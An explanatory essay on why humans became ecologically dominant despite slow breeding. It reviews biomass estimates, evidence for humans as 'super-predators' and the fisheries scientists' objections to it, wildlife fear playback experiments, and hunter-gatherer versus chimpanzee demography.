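# Why humans became the dominant species: intelligence, slow reproduction and tools

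## What human dominance means and why it needs explaining

Humans (*Homo sapiens*) are large, slow-breeding apes that originated in Africa, settled every continent except Antarctica and now decide whether many other species survive. Little about their bodies suggests this dominance. People take many years to grow up, usually bear one child at a time, run more slowly than many of the animals they hunt, and have neither claws nor long canine teeth. Researchers have attributed the rise of humans to reasoning, inherited knowledge, cooperation, shared child-rearing, weapons and fire, but still disagree about how much each contributed.

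Biologists who study human origins often use the term ecological dominance, which the zoologist Richard Alexander applied to humans. A species is ecologically dominant when its own members limit its numbers and way of life more than predators, rival species or climate do. Flinn, Geary and Ward (2005), in *Ecological dominance, social competition, and coalitionary arms races*, restate this in terms of natural selection, which acts on a dominant species more through interactions among its members than through outside forces. A species can thrive without meeting that definition. Kudzu, a fast-spreading vine, and the rhinoviruses that cause colds both do very well, but outside forces still shape them. A species without predators, such as the lion, may not be dominant either, because hunger and disease can affect lions more than other lions do.

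*Ecological Dominance*, an entry in a catalogue of human traits from CARTA, a research centre on human origins, defines dominance more loosely, as relative control over the environment. It dates human dominance to *Homo erectus*, about 1.8 million years ago. This is surprisingly early, because hominins (the species on the human branch after it split from the chimpanzee branch) then lived in small, scattered groups and would not have stood out by their numbers. The date is also inferred from fossils, which do not directly record which pressures mattered most.

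### Where humans lead and where they do not

How dominant humans are depends on the measure. They are far from the most numerous animals. There are more than eight billion people, which is a lot for a large mammal, but nematodes (tiny roundworms) outnumber every other kind of animal.

Humans also rank low by mass. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Plants hold about 450 billion of that and bacteria about 70 billion. All animals together hold about 2 billion, and humans hold 0.06 billion, roughly 0.01% of the total. The bacterial figure could be wrong by a factor of ten, but bacteria would still outweigh humans about a hundred times over. Among animals, a single species of Antarctic krill holds about 0.05 billion tonnes, nearly as much as humans, and so do the world's termites. Humans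 stand out only among mammals, where they and their livestock now far outweigh wild species. That imbalance is recent, since *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that the two groups weighed about the same in the 1850s.

Geographic range is stronger evidence of human dominance. Most apes keep to one kind of habitat, while people live in rainforest, desert and Arctic tundra and are still a single species. Bacteria are more widespread, living even in aquifers and in the rock below the seafloor, but humans have a far wider range than any other large land animal.

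Two further measures are a species' power to kill others and its control over which species survive. Ecologists call humans a super-predator because they kill at far higher rates, or across a far wider range of prey, than other top predators. People also breed some species in enormous numbers and clear others away to make room, sometimes without intending to. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the total mass of plants has fallen by about half since civilisation began, and that crops make up only about 2 per cent of what remains. It is hard to name another single species with effects on that scale. The bacteria that first added large amounts of oxygen to the air changed the planet more, but they were a whole lineage rather than one species and took far longer.

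Another measure of dominance is persistence, and humans have not existed for long. CARTA places the common ancestor of living people 100,000 to 300,000 years ago and the start of the genus *Homo* about 2 million years ago. Bacteria have existed for more than 3 billion years. *Homo sapiens* has not yet lasted as long as its extinct relative *Homo erectus*, which survived for well over a million years.

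"Success" is too broad a word for what needs explaining, because plenty of organisms are more numerous, heavier or older than humans. It is odd that one large mammal gained so much power over other species, especially since it breeds slowly, which would normally put a species at risk.

### Slow breeding as a handicap

A species' life history is the schedule on which it grows, reproduces and dies. Mice have a fast life history, maturing within weeks, bearing large litters and dying young. Elephants, apes and humans have a slow one, with late maturity, few offspring, long intervals between births and long lives. Fertility, the number of offspring a female actually bears, differs from fecundity, the number she can produce, though people confuse the two in everyday speech.

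A species with a slow life history is vulnerable to a new predator because it replaces its losses slowly. A population's growth rate, written r, is the proportion by which it grows in a year, and r-max is the highest value it reaches under good conditions. The exploitation rate is the share of the population that a predator kills in a year. If a new predator's kills come on top of the ordinary deaths, the population shrinks whenever the exploitation rate stays above r-max. In an invented example, hunters kill 10 per cent of a herd every year. A species with an r-max of 50 per cent replaces the loss easily, but one with an r-max of 5 per cent shrinks by at least about 5 per cent a year and loses half its number within 14 years. Hunters who are not especially deadly can therefore still cause a lasting decline if they keep killing slightly more animals than the population can replace.

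By this reasoning, humans are among the animals that a super-predator would wipe out first. Their infants make them more vulnerable still, because a human baby is altricial, or helpless at birth, and depends on adults for many years. Flinn and colleagues take this helplessness as a sign that parents and other relatives had already made the infant's surroundings safe. That seems right, since a baby that cannot run or cling well could hardly have evolved among animals that left it alone, but it doesn't explain how the adults supplied the safety and food. Whether the population grows then depends on how long mothers wait between births and how many children live to have their own.

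### A modest body

Adults did not provide that safety through brute strength. Chimpanzees, which along with bonobos are the closest living relatives of humans, have a reputation for superior strength that goes back to tests in the 1920s. Those tests suggested that chimpanzees were three to four times as strong as men for their body mass. *The evolution of human fatigue resistance* is sceptical of the results because the methods were poor and later work did not reproduce them.

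UMass Amherst's *Chimpanzee ‘Super Strength’ and What it Might Mean in Human Muscle Evolution* describes how Matthew O'Neill and colleagues measured chimpanzee muscle directly in 2017. They first reviewed earlier studies and found an average chimpanzee advantage of about 1.5 times. They then measured how hard single muscle fibres could pull and how fast they could shorten, and put the results into a computer model of whole muscles. In the model, chimpanzee muscle had about 1.35 times the maximum dynamic force and power of human muscle of similar size. Individual fibres were much alike in the two species, and the difference came from the mix. Chimpanzees have about twice as many fast-twitch fibres, which are powerful but tire quickly, while human muscle has more slow-twitch fibres, which are weaker but last longer.

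Work on bonobos suggests the same. In *A Comparison of the Force‐Velocity Relationship of Bonobo and Human Muscle Fibers*, Degens, Bobbert and Scholz (2025) found that the two species' fibres produce similar power per unit of volume, though all the bonobo fibres came from one animal.

A test on live animals gave a wider gap. *Exceptional Evolutionary Divergence of Human Muscle and Brain Metabolomes* describes a task in which 42 humans, 5 chimpanzees and 6 macaques pulled adjustable weights. The humans, who included university basketball players and professional climbers, did worse by a factor of almost two. *Jocks versus Geeks*, a commentary on the experiment, lists reasons for caution: the apparatus may have suited some bodies better than others, the species carry their muscle in different places, and the animals were working for food. The two results are compatible because O'Neill's figure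 compares equal amounts of muscle, while the pulling task compares whole animals. Humans are weaker than chimpanzees, but chimpanzee "super strength" is a myth, and basing the puzzle of human dominance on it is an exaggeration.

The gap in speed is much larger. Scott, Goodwin and Wolde say the fastest humans reach just over 10 metres per second and the fastest mammals nearly three times that. The Cheetah Conservation Fund's *Cheetah versus impala each has a competitive edge* (2018) cites Royal Veterinary College researchers who recorded wild cheetahs hunting at up to 58 miles per hour, or about 26 metres per second.

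How a hunter's body compares with its prey's matters more. Wilson, Hubel and colleagues compared lions with zebras and cheetahs with impalas in *Biomechanics of predator–prey arms race in lion, zebra, cheetah and impala* (2018). The cats' muscle fibres were 20 per cent more powerful than their prey's, and the cats had 37 per cent greater acceleration and could brake 72 per cent harder. When the team used these data to simulate hunts, a predator had to be more athletic than its prey to catch enough of it. No human is more athletic than an impala, so humans must have become hunters of large, fast animals by some method other than outsprinting and seizing them.

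Humans could not have relied on their teeth either. In *Human feeding biomechanics*, computer models of human skulls produced molar bite forces of 496 to 756 newtons, although Inuit men have averaged 1,277 newtons in direct tests. *Craniometric Characteristics of Selected Carnivora Species Kept in Captivity* gives lions a bite force of about 16.7 newtons per kilogram of body weight, or about 3,000 newtons for a 180-kilogram animal. The comparison is rough because the methods differ, and it leaves out the lion's canines and claws, for which humans have no equivalent.

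Endurance is the exception. Scott and colleagues call the human ability to keep running unique among primates, though still short of that of the best long-distance mammals. The slow-twitch fibres that deprive humans of some power are consistent with this endurance. So the human body is specialised and has a real strength, but not one that usually makes an animal a top predator.

### Rivals that remain

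Humans have almost no competitors among large predators today, but they once did. *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* describes the change in the notation of population ecology, in which a plus or minus marks the effect of one species on another. While big predators ate hominins, the relationship was plus for the predator and minus for the hominin. Weapons, fire and organised groups made it minus for both. Each side now harmed the other, which is the definition of competition, and hominins eventually won. They won as armed groups. A person who is alone and unarmed is still prey, and tigers, lions and crocodiles still kill people.

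Disease never went away either. Alexander left parasites off his list of the forces that shaped the human intellect, and he may have been right. But the claim would not hold for the rest of the body, since, according to *The Creative Neurons*, a significant part of the genetic change in human evolution came in response to infectious disease. Ecological dominance is a matter of degree, and human dominance is weakest over microbes.

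The main rivals of human groups are other human groups. David Geary, one of the three proponents of the dominance model, argued in Newswise's *Human brains evolved for social competition* that once people controlled other species, the competing interests of other people became the chief obstacle to survival. It is less certain when this began. According to *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*, human groups have grown about a hundred-million-fold over human evolution, and competition between them was low at first because they were small and sparse. Larger and more organised wars came after farming. This is hard to reconcile with the view that rivalry became the leading force 1.8 million years ago, unless most of the early rivalry was within groups.

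### Three things called intelligence

Most people would credit intelligence for how a weak, slow-breeding ape overcame all this, but the word can mean three different things. It can mean an individual's ability to solve problems by working out what causes what and improvising a plan for a situation nobody has met before. It can mean the capacity to learn from others rather than by one's own trial and error, which biologists call social learning. Or it can mean the stored knowledge of a population, including the tools, techniques and facts that its members hold between them and pass on.

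A kayak shows the difference between solving problems and learning from others. A good problem-solver might find out why a hull leaks, while a good social learner can watch a builder and copy the frame. Neither could have produced the whole design alone, and it survives because each generation teaches it to the next. The example comes from the anthropologist Rob Boyd, who said "Nobody invents a kayak" at a workshop on human uniqueness at Arizona State University, according to Scientific American's *Early Humans Used Brain Power, Innovation and Teamwork to Dominate the Planet*.

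Knowledge of this kind is part of cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that people improve over generations until no individual could have invented them alone. Researchers compare the process to a ratchet, a wheel that turns only one way, because each improvement stays in place while somebody adds the next. Social learning by itself is less unusual, and Flinn and colleagues note that great apes also have local traditions that involve it. But a tradition can last a thousand years unchanged, while cumulative culture requires both faithful copying and occasional improvement.

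"Humans won because they are intelligent" therefore combines three claims, and evidence for one may not support another. A population could know a great deal even if its members were no better at solving new problems than their ancestors. A brilliant individual with nobody to learn from would have to start almost from scratch.

### The explanations on offer

According to the cognitive niche hypothesis, humans succeed mainly by reasoning about causes and improvising plans, helped by language and cooperation. According to the cultural niche hypothesis, they succeed mainly by inheriting cumulative culture, which individuals can use without understanding why it works.

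Other researchers explain human dominance through cooperation. They argue that groups with shared goals hunt, forage, migrate and defend themselves in ways that no individual could. A related proposal is that a mother can raise several dependent children at once if fathers, grandmothers and others help to feed and guard them.

Weapons and fire are more material explanations. A thrown or shot weapon lets a weak animal kill a strong one from a distance, and the archaeologist John Shea suggested at the Arizona workshop that complex projectile weapons may have made a broad and resilient way of life possible for humans. Fire frightens predators and cooks food. The primatologist Richard Wrangham proposed at the same workshop that heat softens food and breaks down toxins, which frees energy for a large brain and could explain why humans have small guts and small canines.

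Alexander's followers argue that hominins first gained some freedom from predators and hunger, probably through tools and weapons, and that rivalry between increasingly capable human coalitions then drove the growth of the brain. In their view, much of human intelligence is a result of dominance as well as a cause of it.

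## Field measurements of humans as predators

Ecologists can measure human predation without explaining how humans became so good at it. They estimate what share of a prey population people kill each year and how many species people take from the wild. They also play recordings of human voices to wild animals and film their reactions. Nearly all of this work covers people alive today, many of whom hunt and fish with guns, engines and huge nets, so it mostly describes human dominance with industrial technology.

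### How much of a population people kill

The best-known measurement grew out of Thomas Reimchen's work on a lake in Haida Gwaii, an archipelago off British Columbia. Reimchen, a biologist at the University of Victoria in Canada, spent decades studying small freshwater fish called sticklebacks there. Trout, loons and 20 other predator species ate the sticklebacks, but mostly took young ones. University of Victoria's *Are humans unsustainable ‘super predators’?* says that together they took no more than 2 per cent of the adults, while Smithsonian magazine's *Modern Humans Have Become Superpredators* puts the figure at 5 per cent a year. In the sea nearby, Reimchen saw fishing crews take a far larger share, half or more of the adult salmon in a run.

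Reimchen and three colleagues then looked for the same contrast worldwide in *The Unique Ecology of Human Predators* (Darimont, Fox and colleagues, 2015). They collected 2,125 estimates of annual exploitation rates from more than 300 studies, which covered every continent and ocean except Antarctica. Each estimate gave the share of a prey species' adults that human hunters or fishers, or another predator species, killed in a year. They then compared the median, or middle, rate for humans with that for other predators.

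The gap between people and other predators was widest for fish. A typical marine predator took about 1 per cent of the adult mass of its prey each year, while people took a median of 14 per cent and in extreme cases 80 per cent or more. Raincoast Conservation Foundation's *The human ‘superpredator’ is unique — and unsustainable, study says* (2015) gives the exact ratio as 14.1. People killed large carnivores such as bears, wolves and lions at 9.2 times the rate at which those carnivores killed each other. People killed adult plant-eating land mammals at about the same rate as other predators did.

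The carnivore figure can mislead because lions and wolves seldom hunt other large carnivores for food, and when they do kill one, it is usually in a fight between competitors. The ratio therefore compares human hunting with a rare behavior. It still shows that people are a serious danger to adult carnivores that have little to fear from other animals. Humans kill deer, antelope and other plant-eaters, the prey most people associate with hunting, at about the same rate as other predators do. The name "super-predator" depends mainly on the figures for fish and carnivores.

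### Why the loss of adults does more harm

Most wild predators take the young, which are easier to catch. This harms the prey population less than it seems to, because most young animals would have died before breeding anyway. If only one young fish in a hundred survives to breed, a predator that eats a hundred young fish removes, on average, one future breeder, while a boat that catches a hundred adults removes a hundred breeders. The harm from losing the young may be smaller still, because the survivors have more to eat.

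The biggest adults are also the most valuable to the population. Old, large fish tend to lay the most eggs, sometimes hundreds of thousands in a year. The biologist Boris Worm, who wrote a commentary on the 2015 survey, compares adults to the capital in a bank account and warns that killing them is riskiest in long-lived animals that mature late. In such animals, a female that survives the dangerous early years still has most of her breeding ahead of her.

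Fisheries managers often tell crews to take adults so that the young have more food and grow into the next catch. That can work if enough adults remain, but it can also change the species, because fish that breed late are more likely to be caught before they reproduce. Smithsonian magazine reports that cod, which usually began breeding at about six years old, now begin at about four and a half under heavy fishing and produce fewer offspring.

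### Objections from fisheries scientists

Several fisheries scientists thought the survey's main figure was badly misleading, and Sustainable Fisheries UW, a website on fisheries science, published their replies. Ray Hilborn of the University of Washington objected that the survey compared humans with other predators one species at a time. Dozens of species may eat a given fish, most of them only occasionally, and each minor predator measured lowers the median.

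Hilborn's example is the round sardinella, a small Atlantic fish for which the survey had figures on 15 predators. Nine took 1 per cent or less, but the top three took 71, 44 and 40 per cent. He gives the median as 1 per cent. A fishery that took 14 per cent would therefore kill 14 times as many sardinella as the "typical" predator and still take far less than any of the top three.

Those three figures add up to more than 100 per cent, which can happen if the fish replace themselves during the year or if the estimates come from different times and places. Jeppe Kolding of the University of Bergen raised the first of these problems. The survey divided the yearly catch by the biomass (the mass of fish alive at a given time) and left out any result above 1. In Lake Kariba in Africa, where Kolding had worked, crews catch about 30,000 tonnes a year of a small fish called kapenta, although only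 about 15,000 tonnes are alive at any one time. That gives an exploitation rate of 200 per cent, but kapenta breed so fast that they produce about 75,000 tonnes a year, so the crews take only 40 per cent of what the stock produces. Kolding argued that leaving out cases like this gave too much weight to slow-growing fish near the top of the food chain.

Both scientists also compared human fishing with total natural predation. Hilborn used records for 223 fish stocks and found that fishing killed about half as many adults as natural causes did. Predators cause most natural deaths. Kolding used 129 computer models of marine food webs, covering around 40 per cent of the ocean's surface. In these models, people took as much as natural predators did only from animals near the top of the food web, such as sharks, tuna and salmon. Natural predators took far more of everything else.

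Hilborn is right that people do not catch 14 times as many fish as all the sea's predators do, and anyone who came away from the news coverage believing they do was misled. His own number is still remarkable evidence of dominance, because it means that one land animal kills about half as many adult fish as all their predators in the sea do, at least in the stocks that scientists monitor. Kolding also agrees that people concentrate on the top of the food web. Neither side compares people with the single deadliest natural predator of each prey species, which would settle whether humans deserve the name "super-predator" for fish. The deadliest natural predator of sardinella might well kill more of them than people do, but that is probably not true of tuna.

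The two sides also disagree about what counts as "unsustainable". Hilborn's counterexample is the sockeye salmon of Bristol Bay in Alaska, where people take about two-thirds of the returning adults. Managers there have limited the catch for over a century so that enough fish reach the spawning grounds, and the stocks were at record levels when he wrote his reply. He also cited an estimate by the Food and Agriculture Organization, the UN body that monitors fisheries, that about 30 per cent of the world's fish stocks were overexploited. A fast-breeding fish population can therefore survive a high exploitation rate, though few large mammal populations could survive losing two-thirds of their adults in a year.

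### How many species people use

Humans also stand out among predators for the range of their prey, and this lead is much harder to dispute. In *Humanity’s diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences*, Darimont, Cooke and colleagues (2023) examined records from the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which assesses species' extinction risk and notes what people use them for. People used 14,663 of the 46,755 vertebrate species examined, or 31 per cent. The share was 46 per cent for birds, 42 per cent for ray-finned fishes (the group that includes most fish), 24 per cent for mammals and 8 per cent for amphibians.

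Darimont and colleagues counted any use that removes an animal from the wild as predation, even if the animal survives, because the wild population loses a member either way. Trapping a parrot for a cage therefore counts. Among the land species that people use, almost twice as many are taken for the pet trade as are hunted for food. This definition makes sense for conservation, but most people would not call a parrot trapper a predator. Counting only the species that people eat is closer to the usual meaning, and still gives 8,037 species, or 17 per cent of those examined.

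To compare humans with other animals, the team found 19 wide-ranging predators, including jaguars, owls, killer whales and white sharks, whose diets biologists had recorded in detail. For each one, they counted the vertebrate species in its diet and those that people use in the same area. People used between 5 and 300 times as many species, or between 4 and 122 times as many if only food counts. The highest figure is for the jaguar, which has 9 recorded prey species, compared with 2,707 species that people use across its range. People also used all nine of the jaguar's prey species and 69 per cent of the typical predator's, so humans may be competing for food with many of the predators they also kill.

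The largest ratios are the least reliable. Field biologists have certainly missed some of what jaguars and sharks eat, and the human total includes species that live in only a small part of the predator's range. But IUCN records also omit many human uses. The lowest ratios are more reliable, and even these show that people eat at least four times as many vertebrate species as any of the 19 predators in the area they share.

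Among land birds and mammals, the species that people use tend to be larger and longer-lived than the ones they leave alone. The IUCN considers 1,859 of the vertebrate species that people use, or 13 per cent, to be at risk of extinction and lists human use as a threat to them. Among the mammals that people use, the share is 36 per cent.

### What wild animals fear

If humans are as dangerous as these surveys indicate, other animals should fear them. Biologists test this with playback experiments, in which a hidden speaker plays a sound and a camera records how animals respond. Zanette, Frizzelle and colleagues ran a large one in private reserves bordering South Africa's Kruger National Park, described in *Fear of the human “super predator” pervades the South African savanna* (2023). The area has one of the world's largest remaining lion populations, so animals there are likely to fear lions.

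The team picked 21 waterholes, each more than two kilometres from the next, and worked for six weeks in the dry season. At each waterhole they strapped a camera and speaker to a tree and piled thorny branches around it, so that most animals would be about ten metres away when the sound played. A passing animal triggered the camera, and three seconds later the speaker played one of five sounds for ten seconds: people talking calmly in local languages, lions snarling and growling, dogs barking, gunshots, or birds. The bird sounds were the control, used to show how animals react to harmless noise.

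The type of sound changed every 16 minutes in random order, and all the sounds played at the same volume. There were 8 to 14 recordings of each type, so one alarming voice could not produce the whole result. Observers watched the videos on mute, without knowing what the animal had heard, and noted whether it ran and how long it took to leave. They counted a reaction as a new trial only if more than an hour had passed since that species last heard that type of sound at that waterhole. This left 4,238 trials.

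Animals were twice as likely to run from human voices as from lions, and they left the waterhole 40 per cent faster. Of the 19 kinds of animal, counting eight smaller carnivores as one kind, 18 either ran more often or left sooner when they heard people. The difference in running was statistically significant individually for giraffes, leopards, hyenas, zebras, kudu, warthogs and impala.

Elephants behaved differently. They ran more when they heard lions than when they heard people, but often not away from the lions. Some bunched together and advanced as a group, and some attacked the speaker. None did either when they heard people, and they left the water faster than they did for lions. Adult elephants can usually fight off lions, but not people.

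Gunshots and barking dogs frightened the animals no more than lions did, although hunters in the region use both guns and dogs. Zanette and colleagues conclude that the animals recognise people as the danger. They may be right, but the volume of the recordings could also explain the reaction to gunshots. The speakers played every sound at 60 decibels, about as loud as ordinary conversation. A voice at that volume sounds like a person nearby, while a gunshot could sound like a hunter far away.

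A smaller experiment tested wolves. Kasper, Say-Sallaz and colleagues (2025), in *Wolves and their prey all fear the human “super predator”*, placed similar equipment at 24 sites in Poland's Tuchola Forest, with at least two in each of ten packs' territories. Over 15 weeks of the deer and boar hunting season, it played human voices, barking dogs and birdsong. This gave 101 trials with wolves and 225 with their prey (wild boar and three species of deer). Wolves ran from human voices 2.4 times as often as from birdsong, and their prey did so 3.4 times as often. Wolves also left about twice as fast when they heard human voices.

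The wolves feared people even though Polish law protects them, perhaps because some people shoot them anyway. The experiment gives weaker evidence that wolves fear humans most. Wolves ran somewhat more often from people than from dogs, but with so few trials the difference could easily be chance. The team played no wolf sounds, so their claim that deer and boar fear people more than they fear wolves relies on an earlier experiment with the same prey species. The cameras showed that wolves and their prey were active mostly at night, when people were rarely about. Kasper and colleagues argue that fear of people keeps the animals nocturnal, and that wolves wander into villages to find food, not because they are unafraid.

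Animals do not always fear people, however. The meta-analysis *Are human super-predators always super-scary?* (Dsouza, Shanker and Thaker, 2025) statistically combines 30 years of studies on how animals feed, keep watch and move around people. Where people hunted or fished, the species they targeted spent more time on watch and less time feeding. Tourists and other harmless visitors had a weaker effect, and many species barely reacted to them. The effect of roads and buildings varied greatly between species.

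In some cases animals were less watchful near roads and settlements. Gupta (2026), in *Are human super-predators always “super-scary” to wildlife?*, an article from the Indian Institute of Science, quotes Dsouza's explanation that predators often avoid people, which can make a road or village a refuge for their prey. Maria Thaker adds that people often clear thick vegetation beside roads, which creates good grazing for smaller animals.

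This counts against the strongest reading of the Kruger results, that animals cannot tell a tourist from a hunter and flee from both. But the two kinds of evidence are compatible, because the Kruger speakers played a sudden human voice from ten metres away, in a region where people do hunt, and an animal that runs from that may still graze calmly beside a road. Wild animals seem to fear people roughly in proportion to how much killing people do, as one would expect with a predator. These findings don't explain how people became so good at killing.

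### Hunting with and without industry

According to Smithsonian magazine, the 2015 team credited technology with freeing people from the usual limits on a predator. Weapons make hunting fairly safe for the hunter, boats and nets reach fish in deep water, and freezers let one crew kill far more than it could eat. When prey becomes scarce, a wild predator goes hungry and its numbers fall, but people can keep hunting because they live on crops and livestock. In 2023, Darimont and colleagues suggested that humans' unusual reasoning and cooperation had made the technology possible.

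Neither survey tests these explanations, though all are plausible. Every human population in the data has language, inherited knowledge, cooperation and tools, so comparing humans with jaguars cannot show which of them matters. Comparing groups of people is a little more informative. Zanette and colleagues note that, in the 2015 survey, hunters in North America and Europe killed at considerably higher relative rates than hunters in Africa. Because all these hunters belong to one species, the difference is probably due to equipment, markets, laws and the amount of game left rather than basic human abilities.

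Subsistence hunting, which supplies the hunters' own food and other needs rather than large-scale trade, gives some idea of how people hunt without industry. The 2023 paper cites a worldwide analysis of about 800,000 kill records from subsistence hunters, which identified 504 vertebrate prey species, about 3 per cent of the species that humanity now uses. The hunters preferred a small number of large animals and tended to pass over small ones.

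Subsistence hunters as a group have a wide range of prey compared with other predators. They hunt 504 vertebrate species, nearly four times the average of about 130 for the 19 predators in the 2023 comparison. This is a crude measure, because the 504 species combine the prey of many communities in very different places, and no single village hunts them all. Industry and trade then appear to have widened the range enormously.

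Subsistence hunting and fishing can also be sustainable. Archaeology and oral history indicate that Indigenous communities harvested Pacific herring for thousands of years before industrial fishing made the stocks collapse. But extinctions followed people's arrival on new continents and islands, so preindustrial hunting was probably not always sustainable.

In the 1850s, wild mammals and the combined group of humans and their livestock each weighed about 200 million tonnes, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850*. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. The Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025) puts wild mammals at 60 million tonnes, so their share of the total has fallen from about half to about 5 per cent. Whales and other marine mammals account for most of the loss. Their mass fell from about 130 million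 tonnes to 40 million, chiefly because of industrial hunting. A count of extinctions would miss most of this decline, because only about 2 per cent of marine mammal species went extinct in that time.

The older figures are based on limited data, and even the modern ones are disputed. In an exchange over an earlier estimate, critics used local population densities to estimate a mass of 55 million tonnes for just 158 species of wild mammal. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, called the population sizes behind that result unreasonably high and pointed out that ten species made up about 85 per cent of it. The dispute hardly affects the question of dominance, because adding 55 million tonnes to the present estimate for all wild mammals would raise their share of the total to only about 9 per cent.

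The decline of wild mammals on land began long before 1850. Our World in Data, a research website, estimates that the total mass of land mammals was about 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago, nearly all of it wild, and about 90 million tonnes 10,000 years ago. A quarter of the mass had gone before farming was widespread, when people hunted with spears and other simple weapons. These estimates do not show how much of the loss hunters caused.

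The Weizmann Institute of Science says that the mass of humanity has risen by roughly 700 per cent since 1850, and that of domesticated animals by 400 per cent. That is only about seven generations, far too few for evolution to have made people much cleverer or more cooperative. Much more likely causes are better farming, medicine and machinery, which depended on knowledge people had to accumulate. Human nature may explain why people could accumulate that knowledge, but it cannot explain the timing of the growth.

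## Population data: how a slow-breeding species grew in number

Humans became numerous enough to fill continents and empty fishing grounds, which is unexpected for an ape that bears one child at a time. To find out how this happened, demographers use life tables, which list the chance of dying and the average number of births at each age. Good life tables exist for only a few hunter-gatherer groups and wild chimpanzee communities. All these populations live in the modern world and may differ from ancestral ones, but the hunter-gatherers used no contraception and had little or no modern medicine.

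### A late start and short intervals

Primates breed slowly for mammals, and humans start later than most other primates. Cerrito, Burkart and van Schaik (2026), in *Reading hominin life history in fossil bones and teeth*, put the age at first birth at about 19 for women in mobile hunter-gatherer groups, compared with 10 for gorillas and 15 for orangutans. They think the large human brain, which takes a long time to mature, best explains this slow development. But once women start having babies, they have them faster than other great apes do. Forager mothers wean a child at about two and a half and give birth every 3.7 years on average. Both figures are about 80 per cent higher in chimpanzees and twice as high in orangutans.

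Humans also live longer. The maximum lifespan in hunter-gatherer groups is typically 68 to 79 years, while the other great apes reach 50 to 58 at most in the wild. According to *Perspectives of Homo sapiens lifespan extension*, 37 per cent of wild chimpanzees survive to 15 and only 3 per cent to 45. The anthropologist Karen Kramer writes in Sapiens' *Why Are There So Many Humans?* that a hunter-gatherer child is twice as likely as a wild chimpanzee to reach 15. Between 26 and 43 per cent of hunter-gatherers live to 45, according to *Comparative survival analyses among captive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) in America and Japan*. In zoos, 64 per cent of chimpanzees survive to 15 and 20 per cent to 45. The dangers of the forest therefore cause many early chimpanzee deaths, but chimpanzees also age faster than people, even when keepers feed and protect them.

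The contrast is less clear when populations are compared one by one. Davison and Gurven (2021), in *Human uniqueness*, studied ten small-scale human societies, five of them hunter-gatherers, and seven chimpanzee populations, five of them wild. Using the average hunter-gatherer life table as a baseline, they calculated how much differences in births and deaths at each age raised or lowered each population's growth rate. The main differences between the species were that chimpanzees mature earlier and die more often as adults. On average, babies under one died more often in hunter-gatherer groups than among chimpanzees. Human mortality was lower than in every chimpanzee population only after the age of four.

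Fertility was also similar. A female chimpanzee who lived through all her childbearing years would have about seven young, roughly as many as a woman would. But only 10 per cent of chimpanzees live that long, compared with 33 per cent of hunter-gatherers.

Davison and Gurven report an average of 3.6 years between chimpanzee births, which is close to the human interval and well below the 5.1 to 6.2 years found by other researchers. Their average is low because it includes births that follow an infant's death. A chimpanzee whose infant dies can soon conceive again, so births come about 2.2 years apart when the first infant dies before the age of four and 5.7 years apart when it lives longer. Population growth depends on the young that survive, and chimpanzees space those births widely. A human mother, by contrast, can have another baby after three or four years while the previous child is alive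 and still needs feeding.

Two of the five wild chimpanzee communities were growing, both in Uganda. The table gives selected figures from *Periodic catastrophes over human evolutionary history* (Gurven and Davison, 2019), which used largely the same data.

| Population | Growth per year | Life expectancy at birth | Births per female who lives through her childbearing years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsimane, Bolivia (forage and garden) | 3.8% | 42.8 years | 9.2 |
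| Hadza, Tanzania (hunter-gatherers) | 1.4% | 34.7 years | 6.2 |
| Ju/'hoansi, southern Africa (hunter-gatherers) | 0.2% | 33.9 years | 4.3 |
| Ngogo chimpanzees, Uganda | 3.3% | 33.6 years | 7.9 |
| Kanyawara chimpanzees, Uganda | 0.9% | 20.4 years | 7.9 |
| Gombe chimpanzees, Tanzania | −1.4% | 15.5 years | 6.4 |
| Taï chimpanzees, Ivory Coast | −9.6% | 8.2 years | 7.5 |

The Ngogo chimpanzees grew in number more than twice as fast as the Hadza, so chimpanzee biology does not rule out rapid growth. Ngogo was probably unusually lucky, though. The community had wiped out a neighbouring group and was expanding, and a respiratory infection killed many of its members shortly after the study period. Its growth estimate also uses the birth rate from Kanyawara, because nobody had yet published one for Ngogo. The Taï chimpanzees were unusually unlucky, with outbreaks of Ebola and a respiratory infection.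 Because there were so few groups and their growth rates varied so widely, the difference between the two species was not statistically significant. Still, all ten human societies were growing, while three of the five wild chimpanzee communities were shrinking. That may be partly because researchers could study only the human groups that survived contact with outsiders for long enough.

### Working out a growth rate

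A simple formula connects a life table with population growth:

r ≈ ln(R0) / T

Here r is the growth rate per year. R0, the net reproductive rate, is the average number of daughters a newborn girl will bear, counting girls who die before they bear any. T is the generation time, roughly the average age of mothers when their daughters are born. Dividing the natural logarithm (ln) of R0 by T converts growth per generation into growth per year. If newborn girls go on to bear one daughter each on average, R0 is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the population stays the same size.

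Gurven and Davison calculated that the Hadza population would stop growing if fertility fell to 67 per cent of its actual level. R0 would then be 1, so the actual R0 must be 1 divided by 0.67, or about 1.49. Dividing its natural logarithm, 0.40, by a generation time of 29 years gives a growth rate of 0.0138, or 1.38 per cent a year. The 29 years is the value that fits the published growth rate, but it is reasonable for women who have their children between about 20 and 40.

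Fertility among the Kanyawara chimpanzees would have to fall to 79 per cent of its actual level for the population to stop growing. R0 is therefore about 1.27, and its natural logarithm is 0.236. Dividing this by the appropriate generation time, about 25 years, gives a growth rate of 0.94 per cent a year.

The Hadza population grows faster than the Kanyawara chimpanzee population, even though Hadza generations are longer and surviving mothers have fewer births. A Hadza woman who lives through her childbearing years has about three daughters, but early deaths reduce the average to 1.49, about half that number. A Kanyawara female who lives as long has nearly four daughters, but early deaths reduce the average to 1.27, about a third. Humans have the advantage because more girls live long enough to bear children.

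The advantage is small by the standards of most mammals. If a predator had killed an extra 2 per cent of the Hadza every year, their population would have shrunk instead of growing.

### The forager population paradox

Growth of 1.38 per cent a year is far too fast to have lasted. A population growing at that rate doubles in about 50 years. In ten thousand years it would double about 200 times, enough to turn one couple into more people than there are atoms in the Earth. The human population grew from about 4 million to 425 million between 7,000 and 500 years ago, according to the estimates that Gurven and Davison use. That is about 0.07 per cent a year, and growth over the much longer period before farming was close to zero. Anthropologists call the mismatch between these rates the forager population paradox.

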